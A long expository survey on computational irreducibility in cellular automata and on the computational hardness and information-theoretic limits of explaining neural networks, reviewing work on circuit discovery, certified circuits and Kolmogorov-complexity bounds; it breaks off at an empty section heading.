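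P-completeness mainly matters for parallel computing. If a polynomial number of processors could predict Rule 110's state after t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t, every problem in P would have an equally fast parallel method. Most theorists think that not every problem in P has one, but nobody has proved it, just as nobody has proved that P and NP are different. Rule 90 has such a method, because processors can check the relevant starting cells simultaneously and combine the results in pairs.

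Neary and Woods's simulation and the time hierarchy theorem also show, without relying on an unproven assumption, that no method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row with work that grows only polynomially in the length of the row's description and the number of digits in t. Rule 90 has such a method, so the two automata provably differ.

Neither result rules out a smaller shortcut, such as a method that needs t^1.5 operations instead of t². Both results are about the hardest starting rows, so they leave open how hard it is to predict the pattern from a single black cell, which is the case Zwirn and Delahaye's definition uses.

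### Predicting an outline

A prediction may not need to include the colour of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton without a known shortcut could still be predictable at a lower resolution. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single cell of a new automaton. A map P gives the new cell's colour for each possible block. The new automaton takes one step for every N steps of the original, and the two must always agree. If f is N steps of the original rule, g is one step of the new rule, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring blocks, the condition is

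$$P\big(f(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big) = g\big(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\big)$$

Running the original rule and then blurring the result must therefore give the same answer as blurring first and then running the new rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly for every starting row. Most maps fail because they give two blocks the same colour even though the difference between them later affects the blurred picture.

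Rule 146 is a case where a map succeeds. It makes a cell black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one cell, which was black only if all three were black. The new cells follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black. This works because, under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Long black stretches therefore shrink by one cell at each end per step, regardless of the cells around them.

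The map discards information that affects how the original automaton evolves. Changing one block to another of the same new colour can cause differences in Rule 146's pattern that spread without limit in space and time, but the coarse-grained patterns stay identical. Other coarse-grainings merge only blocks whose differences soon disappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld report in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that, for Rule 110 with blocks of 12 cells, such merging removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block states. They also describe how to simulate Rule 110 with less work by leaving out blocks that can no longer occur, but at any given block size this reduces the work only by a constant factor.

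Rule 146's outline contains very little information for a typical starting row. If each cell is black or white at random, one block in eight starts out all black. After one step of the new automaton, a block is black only if nine starting cells were all black, which happens once in 512 cases. After two steps, fifteen starting cells must have been black, which happens once in 32,768 cases. The outline soon becomes almost completely white, while Rule 146 continues to produce its irregular pattern.

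Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. But some of these are trivial, as they acknowledge for one coarse-graining of Rule 110. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. A map that turns this block black and every other block white satisfies the condition, and the new automaton is Rule 0, which is completely white after one step.

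The same trick works for any rule that cannot produce some pattern, which is true of 226 of the 256 rules. In another 14, as in Rule 90, a cell's new colour depends only on whether the number of black cells in certain positions is odd or even, which brings the total to 240. Having some coarse-graining is therefore weak evidence that a rule has a useful outline, although many of the 226 rules also have better coarse-grainings.

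The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right or black with white. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected they lacked the computing power to find the right maps. But these 16 rules can produce every finite pattern, so the trick with Rule 0 will fail for them at any block size. Less trivial maps might still exist. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search for maps between elementary rules from blocks of four to blocks of seven, by abandoning a partial map as soon as it broke the condition. Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six. They don't know how to prove that a list of coarse-grainings is complete.

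Some outlines are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Grouping its cells into blocks of two gives a three-colour automaton that distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, whose rule leaves some cases unspecified. When they filled in these cases so that a cell keeps its colour, they found an outline that shows only where three kinds of lasting structure are. An automaton that can perform any computation can thus be predictable in outline, though here the predictable part consists of structures that don't change.

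### Wolfram's argument about trained networks

In August 2024, Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that irreducibility also explains why trained networks are hard to understand. He started with a conventional network of about 100 parameters, trained to reproduce a function with several jumps, then replaced it with simpler systems whose workings he could draw.

Most of Wolfram's experiments use "rule arrays", cellular automata in which each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. He treats these choices as roughly equivalent to a network's weights. To train an array, he repeatedly changed one choice at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Using Rules 4 and 146, he obtained patterns that died out after exactly 50 steps. With the logical operations AND and XOR (exclusive or), he trained arrays to compute functions of three on-or-off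 inputs. He also trained arrays on a version of the original function, using the position of a single black cell to represent the number x. One of these runs took 50,000 attempted changes.

The arrays learned their tasks, but Wolfram could see no mechanism in the pictures, and repeated runs gave very different solutions. He inferred that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He expects these computations to be irreducible, so that in general there will be no high-level account of why a trained system works. He also thinks that systems forced to be understandable would lose much of their power. He allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that an observer could describe briefly, but doubts that they will necessarily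 concern anything people want to know.

Sympathetic responses have not tested the claim. Bernstein (2026) recommends the essay in a short note on his website. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites Wolfram for a similar intuition but makes a different argument. Cheng argues that a complete set of human-readable rules for a language model would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules written by specialists. Because expert systems have always been weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set can exist. But those systems used only the rules people managed to write down from interviews with experts. Their failure doesn't show that nobody could derive a larger or better set from a trained model.

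Wolfram's experiments don't establish irreducibility either. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition concerns computations that continue for any number of steps, whereas each trained array has a fixed size. If an array computes a function of three on-or-off inputs, a table with eight rows predicts every output. The function with jumps is also a short description of what the array trained on it computes, for the inputs it was trained for. Wolfram couldn't find an account of how the arrays produce these outputs. He also found no simple description of which starting rows with several black cells lead to which result, but he was looking for visible patterns, and Rule 146 shows that a disordered picture can hide a simple regularity.

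Some of Wolfram's solutions are understandable. A pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps needs only one well-placed use of the second rule. When he started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful single change, he obtained what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to a lifetime task, but the same method got stuck on the function with jumps. He also built arrays by hand from logical formulas. These were easy to follow but considerably larger than the arrays he found through training.

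These comparisons support the narrower claim that random changes tend to find compact solutions that are hard to read, even when readable ones exist. Wolfram writes that training uses "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes". That expectation rests on his arrays' resemblance to automata such as Rule 30, which have not been proven irreducible either. No explanation of these arrays is known, but his evidence does not rule out a short one.

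## Networks that encode a logic puzzle

Predicting a feedforward network's output on one input takes at most one forward pass, but answering a question about all of its inputs can be far harder. A network small enough to work through by hand can encode a logic puzzle, so that finding out whether any input makes it output 1 requires solving the puzzle.

### From a formula to a network

The puzzle is satisfiability, or SAT for short. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Three variables are enough to show how a network can encode it:

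$$(a \text{ or } b)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } a \text{ or } c)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } b \text{ or not } c)$$

Each bracket is a clause. A clause is true if at least one of its terms is true, and the formula is true if all three clauses are. If 1 represents true and 0 represents false, a single ReLU unit can detect when a clause is false.

| Clause | Fails when | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
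| a or b | a = 0 and b = 0 | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| not a or c | a = 1 and c = 0 | ReLU(a − c) |
| not b or not c | b = 1 and c = 1 | ReLU(b + c − 1) |

Each unit outputs 1 if its clause fails and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds the three results and applies a threshold, outputting 1 if the total is zero, meaning no clause has failed, and 0 if the total is higher.

On the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the hidden units give 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs 0. Computing this takes about a dozen operations. One can check whether any input produces a 1 by trying all eight. The inputs (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both do.

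With 60 variables and 60 clauses of three terms each, a run still takes only about 300 operations. But there are now 2⁶⁰ inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 36 years.

Programs called SAT solvers can rule out large groups of assignments at once, and they would solve a formula of this size in a fraction of a second. But for clauses of three terms, the fastest methods with a proven running time need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. That is about ten million steps for 60 variables and around 10⁷⁰ for 600. Running a network with 600 variables and 600 clauses would take about 3,000 operations.

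SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. Translating a formula into a network takes very little computation, so a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 would also solve SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

### Explaining a single decision

People who want an explanation usually want to know why a network gave a particular answer, not whether it ever outputs 1. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turns this question into four precise queries and works out how hard each is to answer for three kinds of model. All three take binary inputs and give a binary output. One kind, the linear model, compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

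| Query | What it asks | Linear models | Decision trees | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Can changing at most k input values reverse the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Do these input values guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Do any k or fewer of the input values guarantee the output? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
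| Count completions | With some values fixed, how many settings of the rest give output 1? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The three-clause network illustrates all four. It outputs 0 when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and changing only a makes it output 1. The values a = 1 and c = 0 are a sufficient reason for the 0, because they make the second clause false whatever b is. No single value is enough, so the smallest sufficient reason has two values. With a fixed at 1, one of the four settings of b and c gives output 1.

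In the table, coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. A single counterexample, for instance, shows that a list of values does not guarantee the output. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if other NP problems could be solved in a single step. Someone who guessed a small sufficient reason would still have to check that its values guarantee the output, and that check is coNP-complete. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems.

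For networks, most of this hardness follows directly from the SAT construction. If a network encodes a formula and outputs 0 on a given input, some number of changes to that input can reverse the output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An empty list of fixed values guarantees the output exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. With no values fixed, counting the completions on which the network outputs 1 means counting the formula's satisfying assignments.

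Linear models avoid most of this because each input value shifts the weighted sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. To reverse a "yes" with k changes, one can change the k values that lower the sum most. If that fails, no other k changes will work. In a decision tree, a program can work up from the leaves, recording at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the other answer. In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others, so neither method works.

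A small sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model, but completions are easier to count for a tree, so the results don't rank one model above the other. Counting completions for a linear model is also easier than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers, and that an approximate count is always feasible. Neither result carries over to networks, because a network whose weights are all 1, −1 or 0, like the three-clause network, can encode any formula built from clauses.

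Making a network shallow doesn't help much either, since the SAT construction needs only one hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues found that depth does matter on a finer scale of difficulty. If the weights have limited precision and an unproven assumption about that scale holds, finding the minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They accept that interpretability is partly subjective and do not claim that their measure is the right definition of it.

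### Finding a circuit

These queries concern only the network's inputs and output. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the corresponding questions about a network's internal parts. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when every neuron outside it is set to zero. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer neurons.

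An example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows why the last two differ. A network receives x₁ and x₂ and combines six components with XOR, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component copies x₂, two copy x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and one is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit with one copy of x₁ and one of x₁ XOR x₂ also outputs x₂, and it is minimal because it fails if either component is removed. But the component that copies x₂ also outputs x₂ by itself, so a researcher who stopped at the two-component circuit would have a correct, minimal explanation but miss the smaller one.

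Adolfi and colleagues also distinguish local circuits, which must match the network on given inputs, from global ones, which must match it on every input. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons is NP-complete even in the local case with a single input. One forward pass gives the network's output on that input, and one more tests any proposed circuit, but it is hard to find a circuit that passes among the exponentially many possible ones.

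The global version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because each candidate has to pass a test over all inputs. A program can translate the local problem into SAT and run a solver on it, but theorists know of no efficient translation for the global problem and don't expect to find one. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in complexity partly explains why some published circuits match a network on a test set but fail on other data.

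A hard problem can become manageable when some feature of it is always small. Theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of the work depends only on that feature and the rest grows polynomially with the size of the input. Adolfi and colleagues give strong evidence that finding sufficient circuits is not tractable in this way, even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. Under these limits, the network can grow only in width.

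The problem remains intractable even if a circuit slightly larger than the minimum is acceptable. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out methods that are wrong in only a few cases, and randomised methods that are either correct with high probability or always correct and usually fast. Always getting within some fixed factor of the minimum, such as twice its size, is an easier goal, which the result about percentages doesn't by itself rule out.

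Similar results hold for other tools that researchers use to study networks. It is NP-hard to find the smallest set of neurons that changes the output when removed, or when clamped to a given value. The same is true of patching, in which a researcher replaces some activations with those from a different input, and of finding a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit.

### Circuit questions that stay easy

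Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal is known to change the output. A search for one can list the neurons in any order and remove the first half. If the output stays the same, the search also removes half of the rest, and if the output changes, it puts back half of those removed. Because the full network produces the right output and an empty one doesn't, repeated halving finds a place in the list where removing one more neuron changes the output, which takes ten tests for 1,024 neurons.

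However, the circuit may be nearly as large as the network. If the first neuron on the list is essential, the method can return every neuron. In the XOR example, a circuit with five of the six components counts as quasi-minimal, though one component would be enough.

A version of patching with the same relaxation also takes polynomial time. So does finding "gnostic" neurons, whose activation is above some level for every example in one list and below it for every example in another. A program only has to run the network on all the examples and compare the activations. Checking whether an output stays the same when any few neurons are removed from a chosen set is feasible if the set is small. To guarantee this for all inputs, the network must also have few possible inputs.

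Adolfi and colleagues use these results to interpret a popular automated method that Arthur Conmy and others published in 2023. The method removes components one at a time, leaving each one out if the network's behaviour barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This may be why its circuits are often useful but also contain parts that do nothing.

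### Worst cases and trained weights

These are all worst-case results, proved using weights chosen to encode a hard problem, so they don't show how hard it is to explain trained networks.

SAT can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because those formulas have structure that solvers can exploit. Trained networks might have helpful structure too. Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions, although a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way.

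Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks may be easier to analyse than the worst case, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which existing methods gave conflicting results or found circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary. This is weak evidence of hardness, because a fast method can also fail if it is a poor method or if the network has no small circuit to find.

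### Restricting explanations to realistic inputs

Explanations might be hard to find because they have to cover unrealistic inputs. A sufficient reason for classifying an image as a 7 has to hold for every setting of the remaining pixels, and nearly all of those settings look like static. An explanation that only had to hold for images of digits might be shorter and easier to find.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied this possibility by adding a detector, a second model that accepts only realistic inputs. An explanation then has to hold only for inputs that the detector accepts. They proved that, under mild conditions, explaining the classifier becomes at least as hard as explaining the detector. Explanation queries for neural networks stay in the same complexity classes, but those for simpler classifiers can move to harder ones.

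Suppose a decision tree outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Any change to that input reverses the output, so finding one is trivial. But if the detector is a network that encodes a formula, the changed input must also be one that the detector accepts, so finding it requires solving the formula. With a network as detector, the minimum change query for decision trees therefore goes from P to NP-complete, and counting completions goes from P to #P-complete.

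Even a linear detector can have this effect on a linear classifier. One threshold can require a weighted sum to be at least T, and the other can require it to be at most T, so the sum must equal T exactly. Finding a valid change then means finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem.

These detectors are as artificial as the networks in the earlier proofs. The framework also allows a detector that accepts every input, so the restricted problem can't be easier in general. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case. Their result shows that restricting inputs to realistic ones doesn't remove the hardness by itself, but the inputs in a particular application could still make explanation easier.

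Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example of how restricting the inputs can shorten an explanation. A fixed digit classifier divides each image into sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 distinct images held back from training, but preserving every prediction on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs required fifteen. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found a pair of inputs that have the same values in the original eleven blocks but receive different predictions.

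For systems described by logic circuits, checking whether even one input variable can be dropped is coNP-complete. Simas could check this for the blocks of this classifier because it has the structure of a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of possible inputs and gives them all the same prediction. Dropping a block fails if two leaves with different predictions contain inputs that agree on every remaining block, so comparing leaves is enough. This classifier has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a computer could try them all, but comparing leaves could also work when there are too many inputs to try.

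If every combination of input values is possible, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves all the decisions. Restricting the combinations can also create several smallest sets. For example, if a system with two on-or-off inputs only ever receives 0, 0 and 1, 1, and must respond differently to them, either input alone is enough. When the allowed combinations are given as a list, checking a proposed set is easy, and a polynomial-time method can find a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

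### Circuits with guarantees on trained networks

Hadad and colleagues tried to find circuits with guarantees in four trained image networks, which have between eight and 72 components. In the digit classifier, which has 10,479 parameters, the components are individual neurons. In the other three, they are convolutional filters, each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in the image.

Each circuit explains the network's behaviour on three images, usually of the same class, and on every image close to one of them. "Close" means that no pixel differs by more than a set amount ε. The guarantee is that, for every such image z,

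$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta$$

where f_G is the network's score for the correct class, f_C is the circuit's score for it, and δ is the tolerance. (TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, has a single numerical output, so they compare that instead.) There are infinitely many such images, so no amount of sampling could establish this. Hadad and colleagues joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and used a verifier called α,β-CROWN to prove bounds on the difference between the two outputs.

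Starting from the full network, they tried removing each component in turn and kept the removal only if the verifier could still certify the guarantee. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a test on the three images alone, which takes less computation, and then checked how many of the resulting circuits also satisfied the guarantee.

| Network | Components | Circuit size, tested on images | Share meeting the guarantee | Time | Circuit size, certified | Time |
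|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sizes and times are averages per circuit. All the certified circuits meet the guarantee by construction and are only slightly larger than the others, but they took thousands of times as long to find. The shares leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier did not finish within its limit of 45 seconds per query.

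Ten minutes is a long time to spend on explaining three digits, but the certificate also covers every image close to them.

These circuits set the removed components to zero, which may be a value they never take in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certified circuits against every combination of values that the removed components could have on nearby images. For the photograph network, this took 90 minutes per circuit and left an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so the explanation was barely smaller than the network. For the digit network, it left 17 of the 31 neurons.

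They then combined the two guarantees on 50 single images of digits and looked for the smallest possible circuits. The digit network has about two billion subsets of components. At 20 seconds per check, roughly the average in the first digit experiment, testing every subset would take about 1,400 years.

Hadad and colleagues avoided this by looking for small sets of components whose removal breaks the guarantee. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Every valid circuit must then contain at least one component from each of these sets, so the size of the smallest selection that includes at least one from each is a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. Finding that selection is another NP-complete problem, but a solver was able to solve it. In some runs, the circuit they had found by removing components one at a time was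 the same size as the bound, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists.

So it is possible, for at least some inputs to a small trained network, to find a circuit and prove that it is a minimum one, even though the general problem is intractable. It is much less clear whether this can work for large models, because every step depends on the verifier, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art networks.

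*Certified Circuits* (2026) can instead guarantee that a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. Its method repeats the search for a circuit on randomly reduced versions of the dataset and leaves out components on which the results are too uncertain. This protects against circuits that depend on a few chance examples, but a stable circuit may still fail to match the network on some inputs.

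## How short a faithful explanation can be

Finding a small circuit can take an enormous amount of computation, but extra computation only helps if a small circuit exists. Similarly, a short explanation of any kind may not exist, because some functions have no description much shorter than a full list of their outputs. A counting argument proves this for almost every possible function, but we can infer much less from it about the functions that networks learn from data.

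### More functions than short descriptions

A function that takes seven bits and gives a yes-or-no answer has 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so a table of 128 answers describes it completely. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

There are far fewer short descriptions than functions. There are 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings of k bits or fewer, so there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁸ descriptions of up to 107 bits. Even if each described a different function, they would cover fewer than one function in 2²⁰ (about a million). For almost every function, the best description is therefore at most 20 bits shorter than the table. This holds for English, computer code and any other language, as long as nobody designs the language around the function.

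In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) applies this argument to AI by treating the explanation of a decision as a form of lossless compression. Since no method can compress everything, he concludes that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never have an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. But the argument proves only that incompressible strings exist, not that any AI's decisions are among them. Yampolskiy also objects that a system limited to explainable decisions would make worse ones. This assumes that the best decisions are sometimes incompressible, which is the point in dispute.

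Any network that fits on a disk takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical function of the same inputs. The network with 327,680 weights takes up about 10.5 million bits, at 32 bits per weight. If its 256 inputs are on-or-off and it gives a yes-or-no answer, the full table of its outputs would have 2²⁵⁶ entries. The weights, trained or not, are therefore a far shorter description than the table, and counting the possible tables doesn't show whether a still shorter one exists. Counting the possible weight files doesn't show this either, because many files produce the same function. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the file but not the outputs.

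### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a general theory on Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. Switching to another programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function. No program can compute K in general, because ruling out every shorter program would require knowing which of them eventually stop.

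For Rao, an AI system is a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is a second function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao measures simplicity by K(g). The complexity gap theorem states that, for some constant c,

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some input } x$$

If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that K(g) < K(f). The shortest perfect explanation of f is therefore exactly K(f) bits long.

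The theorem compares the length of the explanation with K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, not with the number of weights in the network. K(f) is tiny for a network that always outputs zero, however many weights it has. Rao also proves that any function with low complexity has an equally simple explanation with no errors. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a particular large network lacks a short explanation, unless someone can show that K(f) is large.

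The minimum length of a faithful explanation also doesn't show how often a simpler explanation fails. Suppose a function outputs 1 when at least four of its seven input bits are 1, except on five scattered inputs, where the output is reversed. There are about 265 million ways to choose five of the 128 possible inputs, so listing the exceptions takes about 28 bits. An explanation that leaves them out is about 28 bits shorter and still right on the other 123 inputs.

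An explanation can be shorter if some errors are allowed, even when the function is arbitrary. For any seven-bit function, one can store the first 96 answers and use one more bit to record which answer is more common among the other 32. A short fixed program that reads these 97 bits gives the wrong answer on at most 16 of the 128 inputs.

The same trick contradicts another of Rao's theorems, that for nearly all yes-or-no functions of n bits, every explanation of up to roughly 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Storing three-quarters of the table guarantees an error of at most one-eighth. Rao's proof adds up the chances that each possible explanation matches a random function on more than three-quarters of the inputs. This total stays small only for explanations shorter than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, which is 23 bits for seven-bit functions. The theorem does hold below that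 length, so most functions have no explanation that short that is right on more than three-quarters of the inputs.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two input points. To explain one to within an error of δ, Rao divides the input space into small cubes and stores one value for each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two input variables and about 10⁴⁸⁷ for 256. Rao infers that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. However, these figures only give the size of a lookup table, and some smooth functions have much shorter explanations. For example, the average of 256 variables is just as smooth and can be described in one short sentence. This example also refutes Rao's matching lower bound, which is supposed to apply to every smooth function.

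Rao also shows that explanations can be much shorter if they only have to cover some of the inputs, as with Simas's digit classifier.

### Complexity of the task

Rao's theorem does not depend on what a system is for, but Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a system must be complex to perform a complex task well enough. According to their "quadrilemma", four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness.

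They make each condition precise. The model assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each output y given an input x, and it performs well if −log₂ Q(y|x) is small for the outputs that actually occur. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities to any desired precision. They don't define interpretability, but they require a short explanation, because nobody can read or remember a very long one. They measure the complexity of the environment by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, then for some constant c

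$$-\log_2 Q(y|x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) \;\ge\; C(y|x) + c$$

A faithful explanation can be part of a program for producing y. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can encode an output in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, with shorter codes for more likely outputs. The explanation and this code together determine y, so their combined length can't be much less than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

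Suppose the shortest program for an answer y has 1,000 bits and the model gives y a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must then have at least 780 bits, or about 110 characters of plain text, which is short enough to read easily. The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can always produce y by containing a copy of it. The minimum is therefore at most about a page for a chatbot's one-page answer, and there is effectively no minimum for a yes-or-no answer.

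A stronger bound requires treating many answers as a single output. If the table of all 128 answers of a seven-bit function counts as one output, a model that is always right needs an explanation about as long as the shortest description of that table. The counting argument then applies again, but only if the table has no short description.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if a short program achieved the true input-output relation, the environment would not be complex by their measure and the quadrilemma "would not be a problem". They hypothesise that no such program will be found for tasks like writing text, since no program wrote text well before large language models. They accept that they cannot confirm this by calculation, because nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment.

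Randomness also counts as complexity under their definition. If the outputs are 1,000 fair coin flips, C(y|x) is usually about 1,000 bits, but "it flips a fair coin 1,000 times" completely explains the best possible model. The inequality still holds because even that model gives each sequence a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which counts as poor performance.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. They leave these partly faithful explanations to future work, so their theorem sets no limit on them.

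### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that human-readable rules cannot fully capture. This claim is stronger than the complexity gap theorem, which Cheng reads as establishing only a trade-off between explainability and capability. The argument from expert systems, discussed earlier, aims to show that no complete set of human-readable rules for these abilities exists.

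Strictly speaking, a complete set of rules does exist. Yampolskiy notes that one can in principle convert any AI into a huge decision tree made up entirely of "if" statements, though this makes it "human-readable not human-understandable". Cheng might reply that such a tree is too large to qualify, but also maintains that size is not the obstacle, because discrete rules cannot capture a system whose variables all continuously influence one another. But language models run on digital computers, which store every weight and activation with a finite number of digits and update them by discrete rules.

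Cheng also argues that a language model can't explain itself because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. But the theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and it doesn't rule out complete self-description. For example, programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

Even if every short explanation is incomplete, the missing part may not be the valuable part. For the seven-bit function with five exceptions, the simple rule predicts 96 per cent of the answers and leaves out only a list of five inputs. Someone might care most about those five if, for instance, they were the cases in which a machine fails dangerously. But their importance would depend on how people use the function, which doesn't affect the length of its description.

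An explanation of one decision can also be complete when no explanation of the whole system is. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player can check this without knowing how the program evaluates other positions. The sacrifice is explainable even though finding such moves is surely one of the program's valuable abilities.

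Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value and can narrow the most dangerous blind spots. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything valuable is in the part that can't be explained.

### What random weights compute

If networks computed arbitrary functions, the counting argument would imply that nearly all of them have no short faithful explanation. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested which functions networks compute when the input is seven bits. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

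Some functions appeared repeatedly. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. Under this law, the most common function should account for about 1 per cent of draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this extrapolates far beyond the roughly ten orders that can be measured from such a sample.

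The common functions were all simple. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is related to the method behind zip files. It is roughly the number of new patterns that appear as you go through the 128 answers in a fixed order. A function that copies its last input has the table 010101… and scores very low. Other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

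The network was able to compute complicated functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives a formula for the width that lets a network express every function of n bits, and for seven bits and two hidden layers that width is 40. The paper also proves that, for extremely wide networks, adding ReLU layers increases the bias towards functions that give nearly the same answer for every input, so some of the simplicity may be of this rather uninteresting kind.

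### From random to trained networks

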